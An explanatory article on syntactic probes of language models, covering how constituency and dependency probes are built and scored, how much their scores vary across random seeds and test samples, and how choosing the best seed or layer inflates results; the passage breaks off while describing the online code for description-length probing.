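# Run-to-run variance in syntactic probes, and when dependency parsing is a safer probe than constituency parsing

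## Syntactic probes, the two kinds of parse tree, and what counts as a run

A syntactic probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal representations to test whether they contain information about grammar. The language model turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. The probe takes these vectors and predicts some grammatical fact, for example that one word is the subject of another, or that four words form a noun phrase. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, define a probe as "a supervised model for finding information in a representation".

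A probe's score depends on the random numbers its training starts from as well as on the language model, so the same probe trained twice on the same sentences can end with two different scores. The larger the difference, the less a reader can rely on a single published score. The size of the difference may vary with the kind of grammatical analysis.

Most of the evidence comes from models that are now old. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models in *The Grammar of Transformers*. They found that BERT, which Google released in 2018, accounts for 30% of the individual results, and that BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they checked, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though publication bias may inflate that share.

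### From a score to a claim about the model

Researchers call the language model under study the encoder, and they freeze its weights at their pretrained values while the probe trains. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that if the weights could change, the encoder might rearrange its representations to suit the probing task. The score would then reflect what the encoder can learn from a grammar-annotated corpus. With frozen weights, only the probe learns, so any grammatical information in the vectors was there before the probe's training began.

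If a probe labels phrases well in sentences outside its training data, the information behind the labels must be recoverable from the vectors, because the probe is small and the vectors are its only input. Researchers conclude from this that the layer that produced the vectors encodes phrase structure. Graichen and colleagues make the same argument about parts of speech.

A high probe score needs a baseline, because single words predict a good deal of grammar and a probe can learn these regularities by itself. For example, "to Houston" begins with a preposition, so it is probably a prepositional phrase. The baseline could be the same probe's score on an encoder with random weights, or on word vectors that carry no context. *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses context-free vectors. On phrase labels, its probe scored 69.0 with the context-free word vectors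 of BERT-large and 87.0 with the full model, so context accounts for 18 points.

Even a well-controlled probe score is weak evidence of whether a model uses the syntactic information the probe finds. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested 32 open-weight models and found that probing results did not predict how the models did on targeted tests of English syntax. A low score is not much more conclusive. Tenney, Das and Pavlick point out that a pattern the probe misses may still be present.

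### One sentence, two trees

Linguists write the structure of a sentence down in two main ways. Constituency analysis starts from the observation that groups of words behave as units. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, note that "three parties from Brooklyn" can stand before a verb like "arrive", while "from" alone cannot. A constituency tree records these units as phrases nested inside phrases, each with a label: S for the sentence, NP for a noun phrase, VP for a verb phrase, PP for a prepositional phrase. For the sentence "We booked a flight to Houston" it looks like this:

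```
S
├── NP   We
└── VP
    ├── booked
    └── NP
        ├── NP   a flight
        └── PP
            ├── to
            └── NP   Houston
```

A dependency tree links words directly, without grouping them into phrases. Each link runs from a head to a word that depends on it and carries a label for the grammatical relation. Every word has exactly one head, except the root of the sentence, which has none (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Dependency Parsing*). This is the constraint that matters most for scoring. The usual labels come from Universal Dependencies, an annotation project with 37 relations and almost 200 annotated corpora in more than 100 languages.

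```
booked   (root)
├── We        nsubj  (subject)
└── flight    obj    (direct object)
    ├── a         det   (determiner)
    └── Houston   nmod  (nominal modifier)
        └── to        case  (preposition)
```

Each tree breaks down into separate items that a probe can predict.

| Constituency: span and label | Dependency: word, head and label |
|---|---|
| We booked a flight to Houston: S | booked: no head, root |
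| We: NP | We: booked, nsubj |
| booked a flight to Houston: VP | a: flight, det |
| a flight to Houston: NP | flight: booked, obj |
| a flight: NP | to: Houston, case |
| to Houston: PP | Houston: flight, nmod |
| Houston: NP | |

The dependency column always has one row per word, while the number of constituency rows depends on how deeply the phrases nest and how finely the annotators divided them. The two trees also overlap unevenly. In the example, four of the seven phrases consist of a word in the dependency tree plus everything below it ("a flight to Houston" is "flight" and everything below it). The other three, the verb phrase, "a flight" and the bare "Houston", do not. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, measured this overlap on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English sentences with hand-corrected trees. They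 found 97% of the dependency trees' groupings in the constituency trees, but only 54% of the constituency trees' groupings in the dependency trees, so a constituency probe has to recover distinctions that a dependency probe does not.

### Edge probing, step by step

Many probing studies use edge probing, a format that Tenney and colleagues introduced. It treats a wide range of linguistic tasks as predicting the label of a span of words or a pair of spans.

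The encoder first produces a vector $e_i$ for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In a model with many layers, the probe can take a weighted mix of all of them, with weights that it learns during its own training. For BERT-base the mixed vector has 768 numbers, for BERT-large 1,024. Because sizes differ between encoders, the probe then projects every vector down to 256 numbers:

$$e_i^{(k)} = A^{(k)} e_i + b^{(k)}$$

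Here $k$ is 1 for the first span and 2 for the second. Each span has its own matrix $A$ and offset $b$, so the probe can extract different information from a head than from its dependent.

Spans vary in length and the classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the next step pools the vectors of a span into one. The probe computes a weight for each token in the span, makes the weights sum to 1 with a softmax function, and adds the vectors up in those proportions:

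$$z_i^{(k)} = W_{att}^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}, \qquad a^{(k)} = \mathrm{softmax}(z^{(k)}), \qquad r^{(k)} = \sum_i a_i^{(k)} e_i^{(k)}$$

The sum includes only tokens inside the span. To label "a flight to Houston", the probe uses the vectors for those four words but not the vector for "booked". It can use information about the rest of the sentence only if the encoder has already stored it in those four vectors.

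If the task has two spans, the probe joins their pooled vectors end to end, which gives 512 numbers. A small neural network with two layers turns the result into a vector $h$, and a final step gives each possible label its own probability between 0 and 1:

$$P(\mathrm{label}_\ell = 1) = \sigma(Wh + b)_\ell$$

Training adjusts the projections, pooling weights and network together to minimise binary cross-entropy, which rises as the probe gives more probability to wrong labels or less to right ones. Tenney and colleagues checked the probe on held-out data every 1,000 training steps for most tasks and stopped after 20 checks without improvement.

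In this format, constituent labelling takes one span. For example, the input "to Houston" has the label PP. Dependency labelling takes two one-word spans, the dependent and its head, so the input "Houston" and "flight" has the label nmod. Pooling has no effect in dependency labelling unless the encoder splits a word into pieces, because a single token always receives the full weight. A constituent probe has to learn how to pool tokens as well as how to label the span.

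The two tasks differ in their data too. Tenney and colleagues took constituents from the OntoNotes corpus, with 30 labels and 1.9 million training items, and dependencies from the English Web Treebank, with 49 labels and 204,000 items. BERT-large scored 87.0 on constituents and 95.4 on dependencies. This gap does not by itself show that the model encodes dependencies better, because the corpus, label set and amount of training data also differed.

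### Labelling and parsing

In edge probing, the researcher supplies the correct spans. The probe doesn't have to determine that "to Houston" belongs with "flight" and not with "booked", because it is given the pair "Houston" and "flight". Tenney and colleagues chose this design to isolate single phenomena and to use one metric for all tasks. They warn that the scores are not comparable with those of systems that also find the spans. In a labelling task like this, the probe only labels a given structure, while in a parsing task it must predict the structure itself. The terms "constituency probe" and "dependency probe" can refer to either kind of task.

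Hewitt and Manning built the best-known probe for dependency parsing and describe the labelling approach as complementary to their own. Their structural probe learns a single matrix $B$, which transforms the word vectors so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree:

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \left(B(h_i - h_j)\right)^T \left(B(h_i - h_j)\right)$$

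In the example, "We" and "Houston" should end up at a squared distance of 3, because the path between them runs through "booked" and "flight". The predicted parse is the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words in the sentence with the smallest total distance. This tree has no labels or directions, but later probes added them. DepProbe, from *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022), predicts labelled and directed trees with a linear method. It found the right head for 69.7% of words, against 92.1% for a full parser that could also fine-tune the encoder. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the structural probe to recent models alongside the Polar Probe, an extension that recovers direction and relation type.

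For constituency parsing, Arps and colleagues trained three linear classifiers on pairs of neighbouring words. The first predicts the label of the smallest phrase containing both words, the second predicts how deep that phrase is in the tree relative to the phrase for the previous pair, and the third identifies words that form a phrase on their own. Together, these predictions determine a complete tree. The trees reconstructed from RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, scored 82.6 F1, compared with 51.4 for a randomised BERT.

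| | Labelling task | Parsing task |
|---|---|---|
| Constituency | Given "to Houston", predict PP (Tenney and colleagues) | Find all seven phrases and their labels (Arps and colleagues) |
| Dependency | Given "Houston" and "flight", predict nmod (Tenney and colleagues) | Find which words are linked (Hewitt and Manning) |

### What the scores count

Papers usually report constituency results as F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of predicted items that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of correct items that the probe found. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives the general formula, which reduces to $2PR/(P+R)$ when precision and recall have equal weight. In parsing, a predicted phrase counts as correct if it has the same label and the same first and last word as a phrase in the reference tree. *jp-evalb* (2024) describes this as the rule used by evalb, the field's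 standard scoring program.

Suppose a constituency parsing probe attaches "to Houston" to the verb. It then predicts six phrases, all in the reference tree, but misses "a flight to Houston", so precision is 6/6, recall is 6/7 and F1 is 92.3%. A labelling probe cannot make this mistake, but it can label "to Houston" as a verb phrase. With one wrong label among seven, its precision, recall and F1 are all 85.7%.

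F1 can be averaged over a whole test set in two ways. Micro-averaged F1, which Tenney and colleagues report, pools all items, so frequent labels dominate. Macro-averaged F1 is the plain mean of the scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as NP. *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used edge probing on BERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B with macro-averaged F1, 78 constituent labels instead of 30, and only the first token of each span as input. Its constituent score on BERT-base is 54.37, compared with 86.7 in the 2019 study, which used an encoder of the same type and size but differed in nearly everything else.

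Dependency parsing has three common scores. UAS, the unlabelled attachment score, is the share of words with the correct head. LAS, the labelled attachment score, is the share with both the correct head and the correct label. UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the share of links recovered, ignoring direction. A probe could make three errors on the example by labelling "We" as an object, making "booked" the head of "to", and making "to" the head of "Houston".

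| Word | Reference | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| We | booked, nsubj | booked, obj |
| booked | root | root |
| a | flight, det | flight, det |
| flight | booked, obj | booked, obj |
| to | Houston, case | booked, obl |
| Houston | flight, nmod | to, nmod |

Four of six words have the right head, so UAS is 67%. "We" has the right head but the wrong label, so LAS is 50%. UUAS is 80% because the prediction contains four of the five links between words, counting the link between "to" and "Houston" in either direction. Some of this leniency is intentional. Whether a preposition or its noun heads the phrase is partly a convention, and Hewitt and Manning say that probing for distance instead of heads helps to avoid such arbitrary decisions.

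### Runs and spread

A run is one complete training of a probe, from random starting weights to a test-set score. Two runs can differ in several ways, so a report of "variation between runs" means little unless readers know how the runs differed.

The probe seed sets the probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing it takes little compute because the encoder stays the same. The pretraining seed does the same for the encoder, so changing it means pretraining the language model again. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three models that differ by seed, but it uses a behavioural test instead of a probe. The test checks whether a model assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three models averaged 0.061, with a median of 0.020.

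The data sample can also vary between runs. Tenney and colleagues saw this on a small pronoun-resolution task with about 1,000 training examples, where some runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. They reported the average of five runs, each on a random 80% of the training data. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) varies both the seed and the data sample in a pilot study of dependency probes. For each language, it tests probes trained with three seeds on five versions of the test data, in which randomly sampled words replace the originals. Because every seed is paired with every version, the fifteen scores can be used to separate the effect of the seed from that of the sample. The paper describes both effects as small. If the seed and sample changed together in each of the fifteen runs, only their joint effect could be measured.

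Researchers choose the layer and the hyperparameters (the learning rate, the size of the probe, the number of training steps), so these are not sources of random variation. BERT's layers differ systematically in what a probe can recover from them, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick argue that the layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline. A difference between layers is therefore often what a study is trying to measure. It causes problems when two papers each pick their own best layer and a reader mistakes the gap between their scores for noise, or mistakes noise for a difference between layers.

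Spread is the extent to which scores differ between runs, and there are two usual measures. Take five invented scores: 84, 86, 87, 88 and 90. The range is the highest minus the lowest, here 6 points. For the standard deviation, start from the mean, 87. The distances from it are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives a variance of 5, and its square root, 2.24 points, is the standard deviation. (Some software divides by the number of runs itself, which gives exactly 2.)

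The range and the standard deviation can give very different figures for the same runs. *Morphological Inflection* (2023), a study of models that learn word endings, reports both over five random data samples per condition. For English with the larger training set, the average range was 8.38 points and the average standard deviation was 3.54. The range also depends on the number of runs, since another run can widen it but never narrow it. A sixth score of 80 would widen the range in the invented example from 6 to 10. This makes a range from three seeds hard to compare with one from twenty-five.

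Papers do not always make clear which measure follows a "±". Zhou and colleagues report 54.37±0.25 for constituents on BERT over five seeds. They call the second figure the variance in their text, but use "standard deviation" in the caption of another table. If 0.25 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.5, twice as large. Tenney and colleagues instead report confidence intervals, of ±0.5 or less for their constituent and dependency scores, but describe repeated runs only for the pronoun task. An interval around a single run can reflect the limited number of test items, but it does not measure how much the score would change with another seed.

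Run-to-run variance matters in practice when scores are close. For BERT-large, Hewitt and Manning report a UUAS of 82.5 at layer 15 and 81.7 at layer 16. If repeated runs at each layer had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the ranking of the two layers would be reliable. If the standard deviation were 1 point and the true gap were 0.8, layer 16 would score higher in more than a quarter of new pairs of runs.

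## How training the probe makes its score vary

If the encoder stays fixed, every run of a probe uses the same vectors and labels, so any difference in score comes from the probe's training. Between runs, the score can change by a single test item for the simplest probes and by several points for a probe with hidden layers.

### Where chance enters training

A probe usually starts with random weights. A network with hidden layers needs them, because hidden units that started identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. Training then shuffles the examples and adjusts the weights after each small batch, so a different order leads to different updates. Some probes also use dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each training step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Early stopping can amplify these differences. It ends training once the score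 on held-out data stops improving, and because that score fluctuates, two runs may stop at quite different points.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared sources of variance on five tasks, two of which used BERT. They varied one source at a time, 200 times each, while holding the others fixed. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance as redrawing the training data, and about as much as reordering the examples. These experiments trained or fine-tuned larger networks, so the proportions may differ for a small probe on frozen vectors.

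Fixing one source of randomness may not reduce the spread much. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated an earlier finding that changing one bit in the starting weights can make two networks' predictions differ as much as those from two separate runs, though the result depends on how long training lasts. This happens because training is extremely sensitive to small differences early on, and any of the random choices can introduce one.

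### Why logistic regression settles in one place

Logistic regression has no hidden layers. With two possible labels, it multiplies each number in the vector $x_i$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability $p_i$. Training looks for the weights $w$ that minimise the cross-entropy, usually with a penalty on large weights:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

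Here $y_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on the correct label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix of second derivatives describes how this function curves:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^T + \lambda I$$

The first term never curves downwards and the second curves upwards in every direction, so the function is convex, like a bowl, with exactly one lowest point. Different starting weights and batch orders lead to that same point if training continues long enough. When Jordan repeatedly trained a linear model with such a penalty on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 points. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) fit logistic-regression probes to models of brain recordings. With a fixed split into training and test data, their probe gives the same result every time,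 so they report one number without an error bar.

A hidden layer removes this guarantee. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a network with different weights but identical predictions. Halfway between the two sets of weights, the two units are identical to each other and the loss is usually higher. A convex function cannot rise between two of its lowest points, so the loss is no longer convex. The network can also have low points that give different predictions, and the starting weights and batch order then determine which one a run reaches.

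Even for logistic regression, the argument needs a penalty and enough training steps. Suppose there is no penalty and some boundary separates the training labels perfectly. Doubling the weights that define this boundary always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that training still approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples, whatever the starting weights. But *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives a convergence rate of $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the remaining distance. A linear probe that stops after a few hundred steps can therefore still depend on its starting weights.

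Perfectly separable training data is common in probing because the vectors have so many dimensions. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) tested five encoders on five linguistic tasks. A linear classifier could fit the training set without error in 24 of the 25 combinations.

### Ten runs of 21 probes

The same paper records in unusual detail how probes vary between runs. Zhou and Srikumar trained 21 probes on each of the five encoders: one logistic regression, four networks with one hidden layer and sixteen with two. They chose the penalty strength for each probe by cross-validation, then trained the probe ten times from different starting weights.

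The task was to label the semantic role of a preposition or possessive, for example whether "our" in "our new mobile number" marks a possessor. There are 46 roles, 4,282 training items and 457 test items. The task mostly concerns meaning and involves no parse tree, so the results show how much a probe's score can vary, but not how much it would vary for constituency or dependency parsing.

The table gives the range of the ten accuracies in percentage points. The averages are over all five encoders.

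| Probe | Designs per encoder | Average range | Smallest range | Largest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| One hidden layer | 4 | 2.45 | 1.09 | 3.50 |
| Two hidden layers | 16 | 3.34 | 1.53 | 7.88 |

The narrowest and widest ranges both come from BERT-large. Logistic regression ranged from 72.21 to 72.43, which is 330 or 331 correct answers out of 457. Its average of 72.25 implies that eight runs got 330 right and two got 331. A network with two hidden layers of 128 and 256 units ranged from 64.33 to 72.21, a difference of 36 items, and its best run only equalled the worst run of logistic regression.

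The 7.88-point range is the largest of 105. A typical network with two hidden layers varied by about 3 points, still seven times as much as logistic regression. The number of units doesn't predict the spread well. On BERT-large, hidden layers of 128 and then 32 units gave a range of 2.41 points, while the reverse order gave 5.04.

A linear probe's scores vary less, but it can miss information that a network would detect. On BERT-base, a network with layers of 256 and 128 units had the highest average score, 77.48, with a standard deviation of 0.92. Logistic regression never scored above 76.59 on that model. The paper's dependency-labelling probes varied much less, though their test set was more than ten times as large.

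### Seed spread and sampling error

The range of 0.22 points shows only that the same probe, retrained on the same data and tested on the same 457 words, would score almost the same again. It doesn't show that the score of 72.25 is accurate to a fraction of a point, because another 457 words could contain more or fewer difficult cases and give quite a different result.

The binomial formula estimates the size of this sampling error. If a probe has a probability $p$ of labelling any given item correctly, and its errors are independent, the standard error of its accuracy on $n$ items is

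$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 77% on 457 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 457} = 0.0197$, or about 2 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 81%. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched well with the variation they observed when they resampled the data in three classification tasks. They note that the true error is larger if mistakes are correlated. Correlated mistakes are likely in parsing, where one wrong attachment can lead to further errors in the same sentence.

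The two kinds of variation call for different remedies. Averaging over $k$ runs reduces the seed variance but leaves the test set as it was:

$$\text{variance of the average} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{k} + \sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

For the best network on BERT-base, averaging ten runs reduces the error due to the seed from 0.92 points to 0.29. Most of the 2 points of sampling error remains, and only more test items can reduce it. For logistic regression, which hardly varies between runs, $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is nearly all of the binomial error. For a network it is somewhat smaller, because the binomial error of a single run includes some of the variation due to the seed. Adding the full binomial error to the seed variance would count that variation twice.

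A small test set also exaggerates the differences between seeds. If two networks are equally good overall but make different guesses on hard items, one will probably get a few more right on a test set of 457 items. Jordan proved that the variance between seeds on a finite test set is, on average, at least as large as the variance in their true accuracy. In 60,000 full-length training runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.149 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.033 points in true accuracy. The quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by just 0.02 points.

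Runs with different seeds can also differ in true accuracy. After much shorter training on the same images, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.52 points, nearly all of the 0.56 observed. Jordan also fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For BERT-base, the estimated true standard deviation was 0.21 points, against 0.80 on the test set. For BERT-large, it was 2.08 against 2.24, so some runs really were worse than others. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so a probe on a frozen encoder may behave differently.

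The preposition results fit the first pattern fairly well. If errors were independent between items, the seed standard deviation could be at most about 2 points on 457 items at 75% accuracy. The average range of 3.34 points over ten runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1, well below that limit. Most of the networks could therefore be equally good across seeds and differ only by chance on hard items. The case with a range of 7.88 points is harder to explain this way, but could be an extreme draw among 105. Scoring the same ten runs on two halves of the test set would help show whether chance explains the differences.

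When two probes are scored on the same test set, the binomial error of each score is a poor measure of the uncertainty in their difference, because the same items tend to be hard for both. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) use McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which exactly one probe is right. If one probe alone is right on $b$ items and the other alone on $c$, the statistic is $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. With counts of 30 and 15, the statistic is 5, above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the difference is significant. If the counts are 60 and 45 instead, the difference in accuracy is still 3.3 points, but the statistic is only 2.1. Zhu and colleagues repeat the comparison for several probe seeds so that their estimate of the test's reliability does not depend on one pair of runs.

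Published seed results sometimes combine the two kinds of variation. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), each of three seeds sets both the starting weights and the division into training and test data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a standard deviation under 0.02 for 10 of 11 language models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its seeds change the division of the data. Jeon and colleagues use seeds that redraw the data on some benchmarks but not others, and they state which. A spread from redrawn data cannot be compared directly with the spread across the ten runs on prepositions, which all used the same test items.

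### The type of probe and the amount of training data

A researcher could avoid most seed variation by using logistic regression, but the choice of probe can also change the result. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested how much conclusions depend on such choices. They compared seven encoders that turn a sentence into one vector. Their nine English tasks included predicting the depth of a sentence's constituency tree and the distance between subject and verb. For each task, they combined four types of classifier with six training-set sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 examples.

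Most probing studies want to know which encoder does better, so the paper measures whether two settings rank the encoders alike. For a classifier $c$ and training sizes $s$ and $t$, its measure is

$$\mathrm{sim}_c(s,t) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\rho\left(\mathbf{c}_i(s),\, \mathbf{c}_i(t)\right)$$

The vector $\mathbf{c}_i(s)$ contains the seven encoders' scores on task $i$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two such vectors. A value of 1 means that the amount of training data doesn't affect the comparison. The paper sets very uncertain correlations to zero.

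Across pairs of training sizes, the average correlation was 0.81 for logistic regression, 0.84 for a neural network with one hidden layer, and only 0.67 for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every number in the vector as independent evidence. Changing the classifier had a larger effect than changing the training size. The average correlation was 0.79 between logistic regression and the neural network, but only 0.20 between logistic regression and naive Bayes. A study using naive Bayes could easily have ranked the same encoders in a different order.

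Eger and colleagues then looked for the most representative combination of classifier and training size. For each task, they found the ranking of encoders with the most support across all combinations, and correlated each combination's own ranking with it. A combination's stability score is the sum of its correlations over the nine tasks, counting only those of at least 0.75, so the maximum is 9. Logistic regression with 10,000 training examples scored highest at 7.6, followed by logistic regression with 20,000 at 7.3. Naive Bayes was the least stable.

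Across the four classifiers, results from training sets of 2,000 and 100,000 examples agreed least with results from the other sizes, although 100,000 is the default in SentEval, a widely used probing toolkit. The measure may partly explain this, because 2,000 and 100,000 are the smallest and largest sizes and so are further from the others, on average, than 10,000 or 20,000 is.

The stability score rises with agreement with the majority, and the majority depends on which classifiers are compared. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking their stable region for a "region of truth". With only seven encoders, a few changes in rank can also alter a correlation considerably. The results support logistic regression with a moderate amount of data as a reasonable default for English, but they do not prove that its ranking is correct.

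### Three seeds on current models

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports probe results for three seeds on seven models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-4 families. The probe predicts which of two named people carries out an action, which is two-way classification rather than parsing. For example, Mary leaves in "John told Mary to leave", while John leaves in "John promised Mary to leave". The study uses 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, and tests each one with a probe trained on the other 47.

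With so few sentences, every accuracy is a multiple of 1/48, or 2.1 points. The table converts the published accuracies back into numbers of correct answers. The last column gives the paper's standard deviations in points.

| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range (items) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 45 | 45 | 43 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 40 | 39 | 43 | 4 | 3.5 |
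| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 48 | 47 | 47 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 39 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 29 | 23 | 30 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 31 | 29 | 35 | 6 | 5.2 |

These probes are logistic regressions, yet some of their scores vary by several items, possibly because of how the probes are trained. They train for exactly 100 passes through the data, with no penalty on large weights. The vectors have many more dimensions than there are training sentences, so a boundary that separates the labels perfectly almost certainly exists, and the loss has no lowest point. Different starting weights can then lead to different boundaries by the time training stops.

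Lu and colleagues describe the probe accuracies as stable across seeds. That is reasonable for the Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-1B Base, but harder to accept for Gemma-4 E4B Base, whose accuracy was 60.4%, 47.9% (below chance) and 62.5% across three seeds. Its standard deviation of 6.4 points comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 7.9 points.

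The difference matters for the paper's argument that probes recover at least as much from a model's internal vectors as the model's own output layer can. For Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the probe leads by 17 points, and still by about 15 with the lowest-scoring of the three seeds. For Gemma-4 E4B Base, the probe and the output layer tie at 60.4% with the first seed. The second seed's probe scores well below that, although it might have done better on another layer.

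Llama-3.2-1B Instruct scored 30 out of 48 with all three probes, but 62.5% is still an imprecise estimate because the binomial standard error for 48 items at that accuracy is 7 percentage points. The three probes may also have been right on different sets of 30 sentences.

### Choosing the best seed or the best layer

Reporting only the best of several runs makes a probe look better than it is. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten averages 1.54. For the BERT-base network with a standard deviation of 0.92, the best of ten should exceed the average by about 1.4 points. Its actual best was 78.77, 1.3 points above its average of 77.48.

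This bias favours probes whose scores vary more, so it can change which probe appears best. On BERT-large, two neural networks reached the highest accuracy in any single run, 73.96, while logistic regression never exceeded 72.43. But logistic regression had the highest average over ten runs of all 21 probes. A researcher who compared only best runs would therefore conclude that the roles need a non-linear probe, the opposite of what they would conclude from the averages.

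Researchers can legitimately choose a seed on validation data and then report its score on separate test data. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists this kind of model selection as a safe use of seeds, along with combining several runs into one model and measuring sensitivity to the seed. It describes relying on a single fixed seed as risky, as well as comparing systems by their distributions of scores when only the seed varies. More than half of the 85 language-processing articles in its sample contained a risky use.

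Choosing the best layer creates the same problem, with more candidates. Lu and colleagues report the highest accuracy over all layers and five ways of combining the word vectors, and acknowledge that the result is optimistic. If 40 probes guessed independently at random on 48 two-way items, the best would get 31 or 32 right on average, about 66%. Neighbouring layers produce similar vectors, so the errors of 40 real probes would not be independent and they would gain less from selection. Even so, selection alone could explain the best scores of 60.4% for Gemma-4 E4B Base and 62.5% for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, though not the near-perfect scores of Qwen3-14B Instruct.

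The solution is to choose the layer without looking at the test scores. Jeon and colleagues measured what difference this makes by defining a selection penalty:

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

Here $M_s^{\text{test}}$ is the test score at layer $s$, and $\hat{s}$ is the layer with the best validation score. The penalty averaged 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reached 0.191 in one case. A layer chosen by its test score cannot do worse than the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates. When the researchers chose the layer by validation score instead, the comparison with the output layer reversed in 9 of 36 cases.

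The penalty can be much smaller in language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 12 layers in each of 16 models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter. It divided 800 examples per task into three parts and chose the layer for each part using the other two. Choosing on the test scores would have raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task. Some benchmarks in the brain-recording study tested generalisation to new people, with as few as two in the test set, so the best layer for one group may not have been the best for another. A syntactic probe whose validation set is large and similar to its test set should be closer to the spelling result, but a gap of a point or two can still reorder neighbouring layers, whose ranking can also change with the probe seed.

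## Description length as a steadier score than accuracy

Averaging over several seeds is one way to handle layer rankings that change from run to run. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed changing the score instead. They measure codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the encoder's vectors. The more clearly the vectors separate the labels, the fewer bits are needed.

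### From probabilities to bits

Suppose Alice has the vectors and the correct labels, while Bob has only the vectors. If there are $K$ possible labels and Alice treats them all as equally likely, she needs $\log_2 K$ bits to send Bob each label. For the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, that is about 5.5 bits per word.

If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, Alice can use short codes for labels with a high predicted probability and long codes for the rest. In the best possible code, a label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 0.99 takes 0.014 bits. The sum over all labels is the cross-entropy, in bits, that the probe minimises in training.

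However, Bob does not have Alice's trained probe. If the codelength counted only the labels, a large probe could memorise them all and the code would shrink to almost nothing, even for meaningless vectors. The codelength therefore has to include the bits needed to describe the probe. Voita and Titov estimate this total with two codes, one online and one variational.

### The online code

With the online code, also known as the prequential code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree in advance on its architecture, its training procedure and the random seed. They divide the $n$ items into blocks that end at items $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and then proceed as follows:

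1. Alice sends the labels of the first block at $\log_2 K$ bits each.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. Because they use the same seed, their probes are identical.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block, at $-\log_2 p$ bits per label.
4. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and Alice encodes the following block with it. They repeat this until Bob has every label.

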